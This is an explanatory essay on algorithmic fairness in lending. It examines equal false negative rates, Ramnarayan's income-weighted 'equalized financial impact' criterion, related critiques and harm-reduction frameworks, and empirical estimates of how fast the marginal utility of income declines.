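# Equal false negative rates in lending when a loan is worth more to some groups than to others

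## What equal false negative rates require of a lender

Lenders use statistical predictions to decide who gets a loan, and some of the people they turn away would have repaid. Equal opportunity, a fairness criterion introduced in computer science in 2016, requires lenders to turn away the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group, whether the groups differ by race, sex or something else. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, objected that equal rates of wrongful refusal can still harm some groups more than others, because a loan may matter more to a poor applicant than to a rich one. Judging that objection requires knowing how a lender sorts its applicants and what problem the 2016 criterion was meant to solve.

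### Scores, thresholds and errors

When a lender decides whether to grant a loan, nobody knows whether the applicant will repay. The lender has records of past borrowers' incomes, debts, and promptness in paying. It uses these to build a statistical model that gives each new application a score, treated here as an estimated probability of repayment. It then chooses an approval threshold, the lowest score at which it will grant a loan.

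The threshold depends on what mistakes cost the lender. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt use an invented bank that earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. If an applicant will repay with probability q, the bank expects to make 300q − 700(1 − q) dollars, which is above zero only when q exceeds 0.7. A bank that cares only about profit therefore approves only applicants whose chance of repaying is above 70 per cent, and this threshold would be higher if defaults cost more.

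Scores never separate the two kinds of applicant cleanly. Some people with poor scores would have repaid, and some with good scores default, so every threshold produces errors of both kinds. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 800 would repay:

| | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | 640 (true positives) | 60 (false positives) | 700 |
| **Refused** | 160 (false negatives) | 140 (true negatives) | 300 |
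| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

A qualified applicant is someone who would repay the loan if the lender granted it. A false negative is a qualified applicant whom the lender refuses, and the false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants who are refused, here 160 out of 800, or 20 per cent. The denominator is the 800 people who would repay, not the 300 who were refused or all 1,000 applicants. A false positive is an applicant who receives a loan and does not repay it, and the false positive rate is the share of applicants who receive a loan among those who would not repay, here 60 out of 200, or 30 per cent. The positive predictive value is calculated among approved applicants instead of among those with a given repayment outcome. It is the share of approved applicants who repay, here 640 out of 700, or 91 per cent.

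Here the positive outcome is always repayment. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that models of loan default often label default as the positive outcome, which swaps false positives and false negatives. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026), a study of default prediction, uses that labeling and applies equal opportunity to the share of actual defaulters that a model identifies. In the terms of the table above, this requires equal false positive rates, not equal false negative rates.

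A lender also can't count the bottom left cell directly, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It has to estimate its false negatives, for instance from how those people handled debts elsewhere.

### Why equal opportunity and not equal approval rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that the false negative rate should be the same in every group. For any two groups a and b,

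P(refused | would repay, group a) = P(refused | would repay, group b),

where the vertical bar means "given that". They wrote the condition in terms of the true positive rate, the share of qualified applicants who get the loan, but that is simply one minus the false negative rate. Equal opportunity puts no condition on the treatment of people who would default. The same paper contains a stricter criterion, equalized odds, under which the false positive rates must match as well.

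The obvious alternative to equal false negative rates was a simpler rule, usually called demographic parity, which requires a lender to approve the same percentage of each group. Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to it, crediting both to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. One is that the rule does not protect the people who most plausibly have a claim to the loan. A lender could choose carefully in one group and almost at random in another and still comply, as long as the percentages matched. This can happen unintentionally if the lender has little data on the second group. *Classification* gives the example of a company that hires this way. The people it chose carelessly go on to perform worse, which gives their group a bad track record that the company's own selection caused.

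The other complaint about requiring equal approval rates is that even a lender that makes no mistakes can break the rule. Suppose 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another would repay, and the lender can predict exactly who. If it approves exactly those people, its approval rates are unequal, and to equalise them it must either refuse people who would repay or lend to people who would not. The same lender satisfies equal opportunity, because its false negative rate is zero in both groups. More generally, better predictions make equal opportunity easier to satisfy.

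When a model is poor at recognising the good applicants in some group, those applicants usually go without loans. A lender bound by equal opportunity has to approve more of that group anyway and absorb the extra defaults, which gives it an incentive to improve the model. Hardt (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, a short companion piece for general readers, stresses that the lender, unlike the applicant, can do so by investing in better prediction.

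The 2016 paper tested the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, divided into four racial groups. A score of 620, a common cutoff for loans at the best rates, corresponded to an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting, and the paper assumed a lender that breaks even at that point. With one cutoff for everybody, black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. With equal approval rates, they were more likely to qualify. The single cutoff kept 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8 per cent, equalized odds 80.2 per cent and equal approval rates 69.8 per cent. A real lender should not expect losses of quite this size, because "default" in these data meant falling 90 days behind on any account, and the chance of default on a single new loan was far lower, around 2 per cent. But the ranking supports the paper's argument,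 since equal opportunity, which protects people who would repay, cost the lender less than a quarter of what equal approval rates cost.

Hardt and colleagues concluded that failing equalized odds is a reason to investigate a score, but that passing proves little about whether the score is fair. The test considers only groups, decisions and outcomes, and they constructed two situations that are identical in those terms yet seem morally different. In one, the score uses group membership itself or a stand-in for it, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which determines repayment and is unequally distributed. Equalized odds rejects both scores.

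### Why one threshold gives unequal rates

Applying the same threshold to everyone seems fair, and it is also efficient. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied judges who decide whether to detain defendants before trial. They proved that a uniform threshold on estimated risk gives the best overall balance of benefits and drawbacks, and that a judge who wants equal false positive rates across groups will in general need a separate threshold for each. Lending has the same structure, so a uniform threshold will not in general give borrowers in different groups equal error rates either.

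Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, traces the answer to what happens when prediction is imperfect. Imagine that every applicant has some true ability to repay, that those with ability above zero would repay, and that the lender sees only financial data that reveal ability in part. The best estimate it can make is then a cautious one, which pulls people towards the average of others who resemble them on paper. In Reich's model the score that an applicant can expect is

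expected score = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × true ability,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. With perfect information γ is 1 and the group average drops out. With poor information γ is small and everybody's score bunches around the group's mean.

Suppose γ = ½ and average ability is 0 in the higher group and −1 in the lower. Two applicants who differ only in their group both have a true ability of 1, so both would repay. The one from the higher group can expect a score of 0.5, and the other a score of 0. If the lender approves only scores above 1, it refuses about 71 per cent of the qualified applicants in the higher group and about 91 per cent in the lower (on Reich's assumption that scores and errors follow bell curves with a variance of 1). If it approves all scores above −1, the rates fall to roughly 2.5 and 12 per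 cent. A strict lender thus creates a wider gap in percentage points than a lenient one, but both leave a gap.

Hiding the group from the lender changes nothing in this model. If income, debts and assets already account for the difference in average ability between the groups, a score that uses only those variables will reproduce the pattern. Reich found this in American survey data, using a model that predicted whether households would manage to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills from their total assets, total debt and monthly income recorded two years earlier. About 93 per cent of people with some education beyond high school reported that they had paid, compared with 89 per cent of the rest. The model did not use education, but at every cutoff the less educated people who paid were less likely to have passed than the more educated people who paid. Among people who failed to pay,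 the less educated were also less likely to have passed.

Reich proved that when two groups repay at different rates and the lender's predictions are imperfect, equal false negative rates require at least one of two conditions. The group with the lower repayment rate must make up a larger share of approved applicants than of qualified applicants, which usually means a lower threshold for its members, or the lender's decisions about that group must be more accurate than its decisions about the other.

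Separate thresholds equalize false negative rates immediately, but lenders react to them. When Reich let a profit-seeking lender choose new cutoffs under the constraint, the approval rate among good payers rose modestly for the lower group and fell for the higher group until the two were equal. Richer data on the lower group, such as household finances and food security, worked better at all but the most lenient cutoffs, raising that group's rate while barely changing the other's. But better data cost money, and many people would not want a bank to have some of the survey variables that helped.

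### Equal errors and equal predictive value

A lender that equalizes error rates usually has to give up something else that looks like fairness. Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value to be the same in every group, so that an approval signals the same chance of repayment whoever receives it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of tools that predict reoffending, showed that the quantities in a table like the one above obey an identity:

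FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the share of the group that would repay, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If p differs between groups and PPV does not, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal across groups.

Suppose a second group also has 1,000 applicants, but only 600 of them would repay. If the lender has the same error rates as in the first group, with 20 per cent false negatives and 30 per cent false positives, it approves 480 people who repay and 120 who do not. In this group 80 per cent of approved applicants repay, against 91 per cent in the first. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) states the general theorem, which it credits to Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, that predictive parity and equal error rates can both hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have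 the same repayment rate.

Equal opportunity equalises only one of the two error rates, so the strict impossibility result does not apply to it. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that it is compatible with predictive parity even when repayment rates differ, provided the false positive rates can differ too. In the example, the lender could keep the false negative rate at 20 per cent and the predictive value at 91 per cent in both groups, but only by approving no more than 45 of the second group's 400 bad risks, compared with 60 of the first group's 200. That requires a model much better at telling good risks from bad in the second group than in the first, and most lenders do not have one.

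A lender that keeps its model unchanged can equalise false negative rates only by moving the threshold. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, simulated 20,000 people in two groups, with positive outcomes in 50 per cent of cases in the first and 30 per cent in the second. Their example concerns high-risk labels, but the numbers apply equally well if the positive outcome is repayment. At a common threshold of 0.50, the false negative rates were 28.2 and 52.6 per cent. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 reduced its false negative rate to 26.6 per cent, but also reduced its positive predictive value from 68.5 to 53.9 per cent, which means that nearly half of the loans granted to that group would fail.

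### What the rate leaves out

All these criteria concern predictions or outcomes at the point of decision, as *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) observes of the standard ones in credit scoring. They don't cover what happens afterwards to the people the lender refused. Marginal utility is relevant here. It is the gain in well-being from one more unit of money, and it is generally thought to fall as people grow richer. An extra fifty dollars may buy proper meals until payday for a student with an empty account, while a surgeon may hardly notice it.

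A lender that wrongly refuses 20 per cent of the qualified applicants in a rich group and 20 per cent of those in a poor group satisfies equal opportunity. The criterion counts each wrongful refusal equally, however much the applicant loses by it.

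## The argument that equal rates can hide unequal harm

Ramnarayan accepted most of equal opportunity. He kept its concern for applicants who would repay, and objected only to the way it counts mistakes. His argument has four premises:

1. The richer people are, the less one more dollar adds to their well-being.
2. Loans follow the same pattern. Among people who would repay, a loan of a given size does more for a poorer borrower than for a richer one.
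3. A lender therefore does more harm when it wrongly refuses a poorer applicant than when it wrongly refuses a richer one.
4. Fairness to qualified applicants requires that a lender's mistakes harm them equally on average in every group, not that the mistakes happen equally often.

If all four are true, a lender with the same false negative rate in a poor group and a rich group treats the poor group unfairly and should make fewer of these mistakes there.

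### How well the premises hold up

Economists widely accept that money is worth less to the rich. The same claim about loans needs more support, because a richer borrower might put the same loan to more profitable use. Ramnarayan gives the example of someone who earns $25,000 a year and can use a loan to buy a car, and then reach better jobs or move to a cheaper area. Someone who earns $120,000 may also profit from a loan, but Ramnarayan thinks the profit would have to be extremely large to matter as much.

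A common model of well-being makes "extremely large" precise. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, marginal utility is proportional to 1/income, and equal percentage gains are worth the same to everyone. A borrower on $25,000 whose car brings in an extra $2,000 a year then benefits as much as a borrower on $120,000 who gains $9,600, since each gain is 8 per cent of income. The premise about loans fails if the richer borrower can make more than 4.8 times as much from the loan. Ramnarayan has no data on how often that happens. He calls the premise plausible and assumes it from then on.

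The claim about wrongful refusals follows easily if the refused applicant doesn't get the loan from another lender.

The last premise is a moral one, and someone could accept the other three and still reject it. Ramnarayan defends it as faithful to the spirit of equal opportunity. He argues that both criteria demand equal treatment for qualified people whatever their group, and that his merely takes "equal treatment" to mean equal average harm instead of an equal rate of error. A critic could reply that a lender owes each qualified applicant the same chance of a correct decision, however badly the applicant needs the money.

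Thomsen's *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* gives some support for looking at harm. It is a philosophical study of automated systems that disadvantage a group without using group membership as an input. Thomsen imagines a hospital whose software distinguishes malignant tumours from benign ones. Untreated malignant tumours kill majority patients but only make minority patients very ill. The software is equally accurate for both groups, but its errors are more often false alarms for the majority and missed tumours for the minority. The hospital could even out the mix by turning some of the majority's false alarms into missed tumours, but more majority patients would then die and no minority patient would be better off. Thomsen concludes that there is no reason at all to do this, and therefore that an unequal pattern of errors can't be bad in itself.

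Thomsen also considers cases where the number of bad outcomes is fixed, as when a university has 100 places and can only change who gets them. Moving rejections from one group to another leaves the number unchanged, but it increases the harm if the second group is more vulnerable. The same would be true of a lender with a fixed sum to lend. This is good evidence that counting bad outcomes leaves out something important. It is weaker evidence that harm should be equal across groups, because Thomsen wants developers to minimise harm rather than spread it equally.

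Ramnarayan also had practical reasons for starting with loans. Economists have estimated how the value of money changes with income, so a lender could roughly quantify the harm, whereas other kinds of decisions would need separate estimates. Many groups that suffered discrimination in the past also have lower incomes today, so considering income tends to help them. But the criterion does not include history itself, so poor groups get the same protection whether or not they were mistreated, and a mistreated group that has since become rich gets no extra protection.

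### The definition

Ramnarayan calls his criterion equalized financial impact. A lender satisfies it if, for any two groups a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(refused, income b | group a₁, would repay) × ψ(b) = Σ P(refused, income b | group a₂, would repay) × ψ(b),

where each sum runs over all incomes b. The harm weight ψ(b) is the well-being that a qualified applicant with income b loses by being refused. Ramnarayan equates it with the marginal utility of a loan of fixed size.

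Each side of the equation is one group's expected harm, the average loss per qualified applicant. For each income, the share of the group's qualified applicants who have that income and whom the lender refuses is multiplied by the harm weight ψ for that income. The sum of these products is the expected harm. If ψ is the same at every income, it cancels from both sides and leaves equal false negative rates, so equal opportunity is the special case in which a refusal hurts everyone equally.

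The sum can also be split into two factors:

expected harm = false negative rate × average harm weight of the people wrongly refused.

Equal opportunity requires groups to have equal false negative rates, but the average harm from a wrongful denial can still differ between them. One group may be poorer overall, or the lender may wrongly reject different kinds of applicants in each group.

Ramnarayan assumes that the weight ψ is never negative, falls smoothly as income rises, and has an upper limit. Its units don't matter, because doubling every weight doubles both sides of the comparison. If ψ were 1/income, with no upper limit, a qualified applicant with an income of $1,000 would count 120 times as much as one with $120,000, and the weight would grow without bound as income approached zero. Ramnarayan points out that a lender might then have to approve every unemployed applicant to comply.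 An upper limit prevents this, but somebody has to choose it, and the choice could greatly affect the result for groups with many very poor members.

How much a loan matters also depends on more than income. A retired person with a small pension and a large house may need a loan less than a salaried parent with no savings, and $25,000 buys more in some places than in others. Ramnarayan leaves out differences of place for simplicity, but allows ψ to depend on assets and other characteristics as well as income. However, the number of labelled examples a lender needs grows roughly exponentially with the number of characteristics.

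### Two groups with very different incomes

Ramnarayan illustrates the problem with one group whose median income is $25,000 and another whose median is $120,000. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone earns their group's median, each group has 1,000 qualified applicants, and ψ is 1/income. If refusing an applicant who earns $120,000 causes one unit of harm, refusing one who earns $25,000 causes 120,000/25,000 = 4.8 units.

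| | Income $25,000 | Income $120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm weight** | 4.8 | 1 |
| **Wrongly refused at equal rates** | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| **Total harm at equal rates** | 960 | 200 |
| **Wrongly refused at equal harm** | 100 (10%) | 480 (48%) |
| **Total harm at equal harm** | 480 | 480 |

A lender with a false negative rate of 20 per cent in both groups satisfies equal opportunity, but the poorer group suffers 960 units of harm and the richer group 200. For the harm to be equal, the richer group's rate would have to be 4.8 times the poorer group's, for instance 48 per cent against 10 per cent.

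The criterion fixes only the ratio between the two groups' rates, so 10 and 48 per cent are just one solution. The lender could keep the richer group's rate at 20 per cent and cut the poorer group's to about 4.2 per cent, which would normally mean a lower approval threshold for the poorer group and more defaults. It could also leave the poorer group's rate at 20 per cent and refuse 96 per cent of qualified applicants in the richer group. This would be levelling down, because some people would lose and nobody would gain. If the lender refuses more than about 20.8 per cent of qualified applicants in the poorer group, even refusing every qualified applicant in the richer group would not equalise the harm.

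Assuming that everyone earns the median income also understates the harm in the poorer group. Suppose half of its members earn $15,000 and the other half $35,000, which keeps the average at $25,000. Their harm weights are 8 and about 3.4, so the average weight is 5.7 instead of 4.8. If the lender's 200 mistakes fall evenly on the two halves, the total harm is about 1,143 units instead of 960. The total is higher because the curve 1/income is steeper at low incomes, so the poorer half raises the average weight more than the better-off half lowers it. This is why the definition applies ψ to each person's income rather than to the group's average.

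The figure of 4.8 depends on the choice of ψ. Ramnarayan suggests that even a crude approximation can give fairer results than equal error rates alone. That is true if the lender underestimates the difference between the groups. A lender that treated a refusal as only twice as bad for the poorer group might choose rates of 10 per cent for that group and 20 per cent for the other. These would produce 480 and 200 units of harm, which are much closer than 960 and 200. Overestimating the difference can make the harm less equal. If a refusal were really only 1.2 times as bad for the poorer group, equal rates of 20 per cent would cause 240 and 200 units of harm, while rates of 10 and 48 per cent would cause 120 and 480.

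### Equal incomes and unequal harm

Two groups can have the same incomes and the same false negative rate and still suffer different amounts of harm. Suppose each group has 1,000 qualified applicants, 500 earning $25,000 and 500 earning $120,000. In the first group, the lender wrongly rejects as many poorer applicants as richer ones. In the second, most of the poorer applicants are recent immigrants with no credit history in the country, so the lender often wrongly rejects them but rarely makes that mistake with the richer applicants.

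| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused, income $25,000** | 100 of 500 | 180 of 500 |
| **Refused, income $120,000** | 100 of 500 | 20 of 500 |
| **False negative rate** | 20% | 20% |
| **Total harm** | 580 | 884 |

The harm is about 50 per cent greater in the second group because the lender's mistakes there fall mostly on poorer applicants. An auditor who compared only the groups' false negative rates and average incomes would miss this difference. Equalized financial impact detects it because it weights each refusal by the applicant's income.

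But equalized financial impact compares only the groups that the lender has chosen to protect. If those groups are men and women, it does not compare rich and poor applicants within each sex. In the example, the lender could wrongly refuse 200 people earning $25,000 in each group and nobody earning $120,000. The harm would be 960 units in each group, so the lender would satisfy the criterion even though everyone it wrongly refused was a poorer applicant. Income affects how much a mistake counts, but the criterion does not protect poorer people as a group unless the lender also compares income bands.

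Any criterion that compares averages has a similar limitation. With false negative rates of 10 and 48 per cent in the earlier case, both groups suffer 480 units of harm. In the poorer group 100 people lose 4.8 units each, and in the richer group 480 people lose one unit each. Adding up the harm treats these outcomes as equivalent, but whether a serious loss for a few people is equivalent to a small loss for many is a separate moral question.

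### What equal opportunity assumes about the value of a loan

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, worked out what someone must believe about the value of a loan for equal opportunity to count as equal treatment. They begin with a utility matrix, a table of how good or bad each possible outcome is for the person concerned:

| | Would repay | Would not repay |
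|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | w₁₁ | w₁₀ |
| **Refused** | w₀₁ | w₀₀ |

Equal opportunity concerns only the people who would repay, so only the left-hand column matters. A qualified applicant receives w₁₁ if the lender approves the loan and w₀₁ if it does not. The average utility of qualified applicants in group a is therefore

w₀₁ + (w₁₁ − w₀₁) × P(approved | would repay, group a).

If w₁₁ and w₀₁ are the same in every group, and are not equal to each other, only the approval rate in this expression can differ between groups. Qualified applicants in two groups then have the same average utility exactly when the lender approves the same share of them, which is what equal opportunity requires. If the two approval rates differ by 10 percentage points, the average utilities differ by a tenth of w₁₁ − w₀₁.

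According to Baumann and colleagues, a bank that applies equal opportunity to men and women assumes that a loan benefits every individual equally, that only people who would repay have a legitimate claim to one, and that fairness means equality even if equality makes both sexes worse off. Each assumption can be disputed, but Ramnarayan disputes only the first. He still compares only people who would repay, and he still asks for equality.

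The assumption that everyone gains equally from a loan is easy to overlook. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) argues that withholding credit from people who deserve it does more social harm than lending to people who may not repay, because refusals badly damage the finances of households in the lower social classes. This supports giving false negatives more weight when the applicant is poor. But the paper's formula assigns one loss to every false negative and another to every false positive, regardless of the applicant's group, and its fairness condition is still equal false negative rates.

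A criterion that counts decisions without measuring their consequences can lead to harmful choices, as a medical case from Baumann and colleagues shows. A new drug cures a cancer but gives some patients severe side effects. A patient loses no healthy life if the drug works without side effects, 0.4 of a year if untreated, and 0.8 of a year if the side effects occur. Treatment is worthwhile only for patients with at least an even chance of avoiding side effects. The hospital already treats everyone who meets that threshold, and a smaller share of minority patients do. If the hospital had to treat the same share of both groups, it would have to give the drug to minority patients it expected to harm or withhold it from majority patients it expected to help.

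Baumann and colleagues note that a fuller version of their matrix could have different values for each group, and cite the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. Expressing Ramnarayan's objection this way shows that he has implicitly chosen which outcome counts as zero. That choice matters a great deal when the groups have different values, but not when they have the same values, because adding a constant to every entry then changes both averages equally.

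Suppose the groups on $25,000 and $120,000 again each have a false negative rate of 20 per cent. If approval counts as zero, a refusal is worth −4.8 to a poorer applicant and −1 to a richer one. The averages across qualified applicants are then −0.96 and −0.2, so the poorer group is worse off, as Ramnarayan holds. If refusal counts as zero instead, a loan is worth 4.8 to a poorer applicant and 1 to a richer one. The averages are then 3.84 and 0.8, so the poorer group appears to benefit more from the lender. To equalise these averages without changing anything for the richer group, the lender would have to refuse about 83 per cent of the poorer group's qualified applicants.

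That result is perverse, since it would deny people loans because loans help them so much. Ramnarayan avoids it by using the lender's correct decision as the baseline for measuring each applicant's loss. This is reasonable if a qualified applicant has a claim to the loan, so that a refusal takes away something the applicant should have had. Someone who thinks lenders are free to offer or withhold loans has less reason to use that baseline. The premise that fairness concerns harm therefore depends on a view about what lenders owe to people who would repay.

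### The harm-reduction framework

Altman, Wood and Vayena also thought that equal error rates can be unfair if errors hurt some groups more. In *A Harm-Reduction Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), which appeared a month before Ramnarayan's paper, they argued that nobody can judge whether an algorithm is fair without considering its foreseeable effects on people's well-being. Ramnarayan describes the two proposals as independent and calls Altman, Wood and Vayena's case for a harm-based approach convincing.

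Altman and colleagues define harm by comparing what happens to a person under a decision with what would have happened under a different one. For a refused borrower, the alternative is the life that person would have had with the loan. Ramnarayan's ψ in effect estimates that difference from income alone. The framework covers more than income. Altman and Wood gave a talk on it while the work was in progress. According to *A Harm-reduction framework for algorithmic accountability*, a Joho the Blog post with notes from the talk, they counted health, satisfaction with life and the choices open to a person as well as wealth, and stressed that harm has to be followed over years. If a refusal led someone to lose a car and then a job, the harm would look much greater after five years than on the day of the decision.

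The same talk included an example that does not involve money. If courts use software to predict reoffending, and its error rates are the same for juveniles and adults, juveniles still bear a greater burden because a jail sentence affects more of the years they have left. The general objection to equal error rates therefore does not depend on the diminishing marginal utility of wealth. It applies whenever the same mistake harms one group more than another. For loans, income provides a way to estimate the difference in harm.

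Altman and colleagues propose two tests of fairness, neither of which requires equal harm, and a decision that fails either one is unfair. A decision fails the first if it imposes predictable harm on some people that is "unconscionably disproportionate" to the benefits it produces elsewhere. It fails the second if it is regressive, meaning that members of disadvantaged groups bear a greater burden for its social benefits. Two of the researchers put the idea more simply in an opinion piece quoted in Campus Technology's *Paper Offers Framework for Reducing Algorithm Bias* (2019), writing that as the use of algorithms grows, vulnerable groups should not bear a disproportionate share of the burden.

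Unlike equalized financial impact, the test of disproportion includes the benefits of strict lending thresholds. These go to the lender, and perhaps to other borrowers too, since fewer defaults can mean lower interest rates. A lender that caused 480 units of harm in each group would satisfy Ramnarayan's criterion, but it could still fail this test if its refusals prevented hardly any defaults. However, it is hard to decide when a disproportion becomes unconscionable, whereas Ramnarayan's equation gives a definite answer once somebody has chosen ψ.

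The test for regressive decisions is closer to Ramnarayan's idea. The lender with 20 per cent false negatives in both groups would fail it, because its poorer applicants bear 960 units of harm and its richer applicants 200. But the test detects only greater harm to the disadvantaged group. Suppose the lender reduced the poorer group's false negative rate to 2 per cent and left the richer group's at 20. The poorer group would then bear 96 units of harm and the richer group 200. The lender would violate equalized financial impact, which protects rich and poor groups alike, but its decisions would not be regressive, because the disadvantaged group would no longer bear the greater harm.

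## How fast the value of money falls with income

In the example with groups earning $25,000 and $120,000, refusing a poorer applicant did 4.8 times as much harm as refusing a richer one. That ratio follows from assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. If marginal utility falls faster or more slowly than this implies, the ratio changes, and so do the false negative rates that would equalize harm between the groups.

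### From Bernoulli to a single parameter

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the value of money follows a logarithm, to solve a puzzle about gambling. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins one ducat if that is the first toss, two if it is the second, four if it is the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds half a ducat to the average prize, so the average is infinite, yet Bernoulli thought any reasonable person would gladly sell their place in the game for 20 ducats. He explained this by proposing that the value of a small gain is inversely proportional to how much someone already has. Adding up gains valued this way produces a logarithm.

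Economists now usually treat Bernoulli's rule as one case of a more general formula, in which well-being at income y is

u(y) = (y^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η), or log y when η = 1.

Marginal utility is then y^(−η), where y is income and η is the elasticity of marginal utility. A 1 per cent rise in income lowers marginal utility by about η per cent. If η = 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If η = 1, it is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and if η = 2, a quarter as much. When one applicant has k times the income of another, the poorer applicant's harm weight is k^η times the richer applicant's.

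| η | Harm weight at $25,000 (weight at $120,000 = 1) | Poorer group's false negative rate for equal harm, if the richer group's is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 2.2 | 9.1% |
| **1** | 4.8 | 4.2% |
| **1.3** | 7.7 | 2.6% |
| **1.6** | 12.3 | 1.6% |
| **2** | 23.0 | 0.9% |

A lender that believes η is 0.5 can wrongly refuse about one in eleven qualified applicants in the poorer group, while a lender that believes η is 2 can wrongly refuse fewer than one in a hundred.

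These ratios are exact only for tiny gains. Marginal utility falls as income rises, so the weight for a larger gain depends on average marginal utility over the whole change, as Hammitt (2026) notes in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*. Suppose a loan would have left each applicant $5,000 a year better off after repayments. With logarithmic utility, the poorer applicant loses log(30,000/25,000) = 0.182 by being refused and the richer one loses log(125,000/120,000) = 0.041, a ratio of about 4.5 instead of 4.8. At η = 1.3 the ratio falls from 7.7 to 7.0, and at η = 2 from 23 to 20. For ordinary loans, this correction is much smaller than the uncertainty about η.

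### Asking people how satisfied they are

Ramnarayan cites Blue and Tweeten (1997), *The estimation of marginal utility of income for application to agricultural policy*, as evidence that researchers can measure the effect of wealth on utility. Blue and Tweeten used interviews with 5,259 American adults, conducted in seven years between 1976 and 1990, and combined each person's answers to 28 questions into an index of quality of life. They then estimated how the index rose with family income, holding constant factors such as age, education, health and marital status. Thirteen of the questions were about confidence in institutions such as banks, Congress and television, which may have little to do with how well someone's life is going.

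The bigger difficulty is choosing the shape of the curve. Blue and Tweeten tried four shapes, and three of them (a quadratic, a square-root curve and a logarithm) fitted the data almost equally well, each explaining between 13.6 and 13.7 per cent of the variation between people. But these three give very different values for an extra dollar to a poor family. For a family on a tenth of the mean income, the dollar is worth 1.5 times what it is worth at the mean on the quadratic curve, 4.1 times on the square-root curve and 10 times on the logarithm.

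None of the curves is believable at every income. On the quadratic, extra income makes a family worse off once it earns more than about $96,000 in 1986 dollars, and on the others the first dollar has infinite value. Blue and Tweeten suggested using the quadratic below the mean income and the square root above it. On that combined curve, a dollar is worth 2.4 times as much to a family on a quarter of the mean income as to one on twice the mean, compared with 8 times as much on the logarithm. So the study Ramnarayan relied on supports diminishing marginal utility, but it doesn't establish whether the difference in a dollar's value to rich and poor families is modest or very large.

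Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, assumed the general formula above and estimated η from six surveys. The surveys covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, with about 212,000 observations in all. Respondents rated their happiness or life satisfaction, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10. The six estimates of η ranged only from 1.19 to 1.34. The combined estimate was 1.26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. That interval puts the harm weight in the lending example between about 6.2 and 8.6.

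Such close agreement between surveys in different languages and countries is impressive, but the confidence interval assumes that one constant η describes everybody, and Blue and Tweeten's results show how much can depend on such an assumption. Layard and colleagues also kept only people aged 30 to 55 and dropped the 5 per cent at each extreme of income, after allowing for characteristics such as education. Among the people they dropped, happiness had no clear relation to income. A lender would rely most on the formula for very poor applicants, about whom these data provide the least information.

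A happiness scale that stops at 10 might also exaggerate η. In an older experiment on perception, people who rated the length of noises from 1 to 7 gave the longer ones ratings that were too close together, and happy people may rate their happiness the same way. If so, a rich person's extra well-being would barely show in their answers. Layard and colleagues looked for this in a German survey that questioned the same people every year. Happier people's answers did vary less from their predicted values, as expected if the top of the scale were compressed. Stretching the scale to compensate lowered the estimate of η only from 1.26 to 1.24.

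### Reading η from bets, savings and taxes

Most estimates of η are based on what people do rather than what they say. Suppose someone with an income of $50,000 faces an even chance of gaining or losing $10,000. If marginal utility falls with income, the loss would hurt more than the gain would help, so this person should be willing to pay about $1,010 to avoid the gamble if η = 1, and $2,000 if η = 2. Economists can therefore estimate η from the price people pay for insurance.

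The answers vary widely. Layard and colleagues cite studies in which game show contestants behaved almost as if η were 0, and insurance buyers as if it were more than 10. A lending model should not use an η of 10. At that value, the person in the example would pay about $6,900 to avoid a gamble that could cost at most $10,000, and refusing the applicant on $25,000 would be 6.5 million times as bad as refusing the one on $120,000.

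Hammitt thinks the method is wrong in principle. Choices between gambles show which one a person prefers but not how much better off it would make them. Somebody who gets the same benefit from every dollar might still dislike taking risks, and their choices would look just like those of someone whose marginal utility falls. The philosophers Matthew Adler and John Broome avoid the problem by assuming that people are neutral towards risks to their well-being, so that caution about money can only come from its diminishing value. Insurance data cannot confirm that assumption, though it may be reasonable.

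η can also be estimated from how people save. People whose marginal utility falls quickly should want to spend similar amounts every year, and should need a high interest rate to postpone spending. Across 158 studies of Americans and Britons, most of them about this kind of choice, the average estimate of η is about 1.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.05. This gives a harm weight of about 12, with a range of 6 to 25. Studies since 2000 average 1.1, which gives a weight of 5.6. Hammitt raises the same objection to this method, since people may want steady spending for its own sake.

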